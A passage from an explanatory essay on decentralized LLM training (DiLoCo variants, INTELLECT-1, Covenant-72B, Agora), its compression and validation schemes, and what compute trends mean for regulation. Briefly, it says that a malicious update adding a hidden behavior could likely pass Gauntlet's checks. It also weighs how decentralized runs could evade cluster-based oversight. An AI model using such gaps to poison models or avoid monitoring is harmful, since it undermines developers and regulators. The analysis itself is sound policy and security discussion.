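The times for Decoupled DiLoCo look idealized. Extra chips were available for half of the compute, so doubling the hardware during that half should reduce the time to 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 if nothing is lost. The other three rows also match this formula, which includes no overhead for adding or removing workers.

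Adding a worker can require a faster link than training does. The new worker copies the parameters and AdamW's two running averages from another worker, a total of three times the model's size, and the others have to wait if this takes more than 24 steps. In the earlier example of 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each and 5-second steps, the new worker must copy 480 gigabits in two minutes, which requires 4 Gbit/s. A company with spare capacity between its sites can easily provide that speed, but a volunteer would find it hard.

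The team tested mixed hardware by running four workers on TPU v5p, a generation of Google's AI chips, and four on another generation, which the paper calls v5e in one place and v6e in another. The slowest workers were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added artificial variation of 10%.

| Quorum and grace window | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 8, no window | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
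| K = 1, no window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| K = 1, with window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually took in the work of only one worker at a time, and the model became much worse. Waiting briefly for the others restored quality without leaving any chips idle. The model was small and trained on 26 billion tokens, but the result suggests a company could keep using old chips alongside new ones.

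### A design for a single owner

Koneputugodage and colleagues describe Decoupled DiLoCo as "aimed at centralized but highly distributed systems". One organization controls all the chips, though they may be far apart. Pathways, Google's software for running computations across many chips, allocates the hardware and coordinates the workers. All the workers rely on one syncer, so whoever operates it controls the shared model.

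The method also assumes that every worker is honest. The syncer calculates weights from token counts that the workers report. A worker that claimed ten times as many tokens as it had processed, in the same number of steps, would get a hundred times the weight. A returning worker copies its parameters from another worker, so it would also copy any tampering. The paper describes no defense against false reports or tampering. A company that runs all its own machines hardly needs one, but a coalition of strangers would have to add protection.

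### Does Google train Gemini this way?

Google has not publicly confirmed that it trains a flagship model with DiLoCo. Douillard calls the decoupled version practical for "production-level" training but names no flagship model trained with it. He also describes tightly synchronized training as highly effective for today's best models. The largest real run in the announcement trained a model with 12 billion parameters.

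The Gemini 2.5 report describes synchronous data-parallel training across multiple data centers. So in 2025, Google could connect its sites well enough to train a leading model without DiLoCo. Google may have changed its methods since, but the public evidence supports only the claim that DiLoCo would be useful to it, mainly for coping with failures and using spare chips.

### Companies without Google's network

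Smaller companies have more to gain from the bandwidth savings. Suppose a startup trains a 32-billion-parameter model on two distant clusters joined by a 25 Gbit/s link. At 16 bits per parameter, sending the model once takes about 20 seconds. If each training step takes 5 seconds, exchanging full gradients at every step would leave the chips waiting for about 80% of the run. With DiLoCo and H = 100, they would wait for about 4% of it, even without overlapping communication and computation.

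A run like this needs far more hardware at each site than a typical volunteer has. The parameters and AdamW's averages alone take 384 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, so each cluster would need at least five H100s just to store them.

Google has also made part of the technique easier to use. MaxText, its open-source software for training language models on TPUs and GPUs, has supported Streaming DiLoCo across groups of TPUs and over low-bandwidth networks since August 19, 2026. A university or startup that rents chips in two places can start from Google's version instead of writing its own, but it still has to pay for enough chips at each site to hold the whole model.

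## Outside projects that pool scattered compute

Prime Intellect moved DiLoCo from simulated links to the public internet. For OpenDiLoCo, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, connected at 127 to 935 Mbit/s. The workers trained independently for about 67 minutes at a time (H = 500), then spent five minutes, or 6.9% of the total time, exchanging outer gradients. In a separate test at the same size, quality held up less well than in the small replication, with a perplexity of 10.52 for data-parallel training, 10.76 for H = 125 and 11.14 for H = 500.

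The company then trained a model nine times as large. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Thirty sponsors lent servers with eight H100s each, and up to 14 servers ran at a time. Only approved sponsors could take part. The team chose H = 100 and sent outer gradients as 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic 400-fold. The servers trained for 38 minutes between exchanges. An exchange typically took under two minutes between American servers, for 96% utilization, and almost eight minutes across three continents, for 83%.

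When 4 of 12 servers dropped out of the run at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. Whenever a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current state. The finished model scored 37.5% on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-7B, trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-2-7B, trained on twice as much, scored 45.3%.

With the same method and network links, a model seven times as large would have needed almost an hour per exchange. A larger run therefore needed much stronger compression, and a run open to strangers also needed a way to detect cheating.

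### How Covenant-72B compresses its updates

In March 2026 the startup Covenant AI presented a 72-billion-parameter model it had trained over the internet with participants it had not approved in advance. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing methods, using SparseLoCo to compress the outer gradients and Gauntlet to select which participants' gradients to use.

SparseLoCo keeps DiLoCo's inner steps and changes what workers send afterwards.

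1. Each worker takes H = 30 inner steps and computes its outer gradient Δ as before.
2. It adds most of the remainder e that it held back in earlier rounds, which gives 0.95·e + Δ.
3. It divides every matrix of the result into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. In each block it keeps the 64 largest of the 4,096 entries and rounds each to one of four values, which takes 2 bits.
4. It sends these entries and saves everything else, including the rounding errors, as the new remainder.
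5. Every worker downloads the selected contributions, averages them and subtracts the average from the shared model.

Each entry also needs a position within its block, which takes 12 bits because a block has 2^12 = 4,096 positions. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit numbers give an 8-fold reduction. Positions make up most of what SparseLoCo sends. The best possible encoding would need only about 7.4 bits per position, but Lidin and colleagues found that coming close to it took too much processing.

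The remainder makes such heavy compression possible because a small change that points the same way each round builds up until it is large enough to send. This may also be why SparseLoCo can do without Nesterov momentum, which accumulates past outer gradients in a similar way. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the SparseLoCo paper, tested the method against DiLoCo on models of 178 million to 2 billion parameters. SparseLoCo leaves the remainder unused for the first 5% of outer steps, which made training more stable.

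Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 workers, each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, a utilization of 94.5%. They give the bandwidth limits as 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads, but communication would take much longer than 70 seconds at those speeds. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 15.8 gigabits, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the other 19 workers' updates at 500 Mbit/s takes another ten minutes, which would reduce utilization to just over 60%. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the transfers would take about a minute and a half, close to the reported time. In that case the workers had connections of up to 4 Gbit/s, which is normal for a data center but much faster than most home connections.

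### Checking and paying strangers

A participant in an open run can send random numbers, copy someone else's work or submit an enormous update that swamps the others. Decoupled DiLoCo was built for a single owner and has no defense against this. Gauntlet defends against it and pays participants in cryptocurrency for useful work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its first use, which was to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

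A program called the validator first runs quick checks on every worker, such as whether it is online and in step with the shared model. It then samples some workers and measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying each one's outer gradient. Because it can't test every worker this way in every round, it keeps a running rating for each, using a system designed for multiplayer games.

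The validator detects copying by checking whether a worker's update lowers the loss more on that worker's assigned text than on other text, as an honest update should. If the update lowers the loss more on the other text, the worker gets a negative score. The workers also rescale the selected updates relative to their median length, so that no single update can dominate the average.

These checks are meant to catch updates that don't improve the model's performance on ordinary text or make it worse. An update that lowers the average loss but also adds a hidden behavior could probably still pass.

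Gauntlet also depends on whoever runs its payment network, a blockchain called Bittensor. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network alone and of suspending payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves responded without addressing the accusations. Both men co-wrote the 2025 paper on Gauntlet. Dare said Covenant would continue its decentralized training elsewhere.

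### Who took part, and what they produced

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the run. On average, 24.4 were submitting updates at any time, and the validator selected 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. Anyone who owned or rented a powerful enough data-center server could join. The project expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, the Nvidia generation after the H100, because DiLoCo requires every worker to hold the whole model. At 32 bits per number, the parameters and AdamW's averages alone take 864 gigabytes, more than the 640 on a server with eight H100s.

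Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two models trained on ordinary clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. All the models were tested without worked examples, which partly explains why INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than in its own report.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72B | 65B | 70B | 10B |
| Training tokens | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T | 1T |
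| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023, after training on little more than half as much text. This doesn't show that SparseLoCo is as good as ordinary training, because the models learned from different text with different recipes. The Covenant team acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled. The team also finished the run on higher-quality data, about a quarter of it instructions with answers, which may have raised the model's scores on exam-style tests such as MMLU. A controlled test would require training the same model on the same text in one data center, which would cost about as much as the original run.

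The newsletter Import AI said in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Training it on about 17 servers at a time is still a considerable achievement.

### Splitting the model across home computers

To include people without such servers, Pluralis Research divided a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages of consecutive layers, so that a participant had to hold only one stage (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times.

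In Agora, a coordinating program called a trainer sends each small batch of text through one machine per stage, then back through the same stages to compute the gradients. Such pipeline parallelism normally needs far too much bandwidth for the internet, but Agora compresses the intermediate results about a hundredfold by restricting each token's 5,120-number vector to combinations of about 51 directions. Machines that hold the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background to stay synchronized, so they never wait for a full exchange like DiLoCo's.

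The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a centralized cluster of H100s, and its final loss was close to that of a centralized reference run. Larger models should suit the method better, since doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each. The advantage shrinks if a larger model also needs more stages, because every batch then passes through more machines.

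Agora widens access, with some limits. Avraham and colleagues set a minimum bandwidth of 200 Mbit/s, more than three times a typical home upload speed. A central service, the Authorizer, checks each machine's hardware and software before admitting it and assigning it a stage. The run was also small, with 330 machines doing about an eighteenth of the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) also see the full-copy requirement as a problem. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* lists it as a core problem of an earlier Bittensor project, in which each participant trained a whole model of up to 14 billion parameters. Their new design splits the model across participants too.

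### Projects that moved away from DiLoCo

Some decentralized projects use methods other than DiLoCo, so their results aren't evidence for it. Nous Research trained its 40-billion-parameter Consilience model with DeMo, an optimizer that exchanges heavily compressed updates at every step, and participants needed approval. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the version of Consilience from the first training run scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing.

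Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This suits scattered machines better than ordinary training does, because most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do alone, even with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 nodes contributed to INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as training the model, according to Epoch AI.

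But the company used a centralized setup for the larger INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI expects the run to help make larger decentralized runs possible. It also suggests that even a company built around decentralized training may prefer a single cluster when it can get one.

### How far behind the frontier

Training a model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens).

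| Run | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience, first run | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Agora's 8.6B model | 2.6 × 10^22 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

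Recent runs have grown more slowly than that. The record rose about eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or just under fivefold a year. At that pace the gap wouldn't close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold rate includes years in which the projects started from almost nothing.

There is plenty of hardware in principle. Epoch AI counts AI chips worth 15.7 million H100s worldwide, of which the largest data centers hold less than 2% each. To estimate how much of this a decentralized project could attract, it looks at two precedents:

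- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Over 100 days that would amount to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
- The machines and facilities behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt-scale AI data center, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI infers that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but doubts they will catch up with the frontier this decade. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because Folding@home's volunteers ran simulations that needed little contact with one another, while DiLoCo loses quality with every worker it adds. Bitcoin mining pays participants directly and uses specialized machines that can't train models, so it shows only how much investment a reward can attract.

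Epoch AI's figure for the throughput of Covenant's network also seems to be ten times too high. The figure is 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 1/300 that of the largest data centers. The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second with 20 workers. Only a throughput near this lower figure is consistent with Folding@home's peak being 30 times as large, so the largest data centers are probably more than 3,000 times as fast as Covenant's network.

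### Less compute at the frontier

The frontier may use less compute than outsiders assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. That limit is about 200 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, not 1,000 times. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models, and he guesses that one of them used around 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

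The gap in compute can shrink without the outsiders' models getting any better. If a lab finds methods that let it train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the gap in FLOP shrinks tenfold but the gap in ability stays the same. Outsiders gain only if they learn the methods too.

Much of the difference also arises after the initial training on text, the stage that DiLoCo and SparseLoCo were built for. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares open reasoning models whose underlying text models had equal perplexity. Over time, their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. That improvement must have come from later training and other changes that perplexity doesn't capture. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models. Covenant's later training used only 14.8 billion tokens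 of example conversations, with no examples of step-by-step reasoning.

### What this means for regulation

Lower compute at the frontier matters more for rules that set a fixed compute threshold. Starting from Covenant-72B, decentralized runs would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two years if their compute grew 20-fold a year, and in a little over three if it grew fivefold. backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements, which rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov answers that whether it does depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. By his estimate, matching one of Anthropic's strongest 2026 models would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the latest improvements.

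A developer using Covenant's method would struggle to reach that level unnoticed. At the speed of Covenant's workers, a 100-day run would need about 2,900 servers with 23,000 B200s in total, and that estimate ignores the quality lost by using so many workers. Inspectors might be able to trace sales of that many data-center chips. A system like Agora would be harder to trace if it ever reached such a scale, because its participants use ordinary graphics cards.

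Many proposals for regulating AI assume that only a few companies with large, visible data centers can train frontier models. Epoch AI points out that these proposals work only while training over the internet stays far behind the frontier, and that decentralized projects limit which models the rules can cover.
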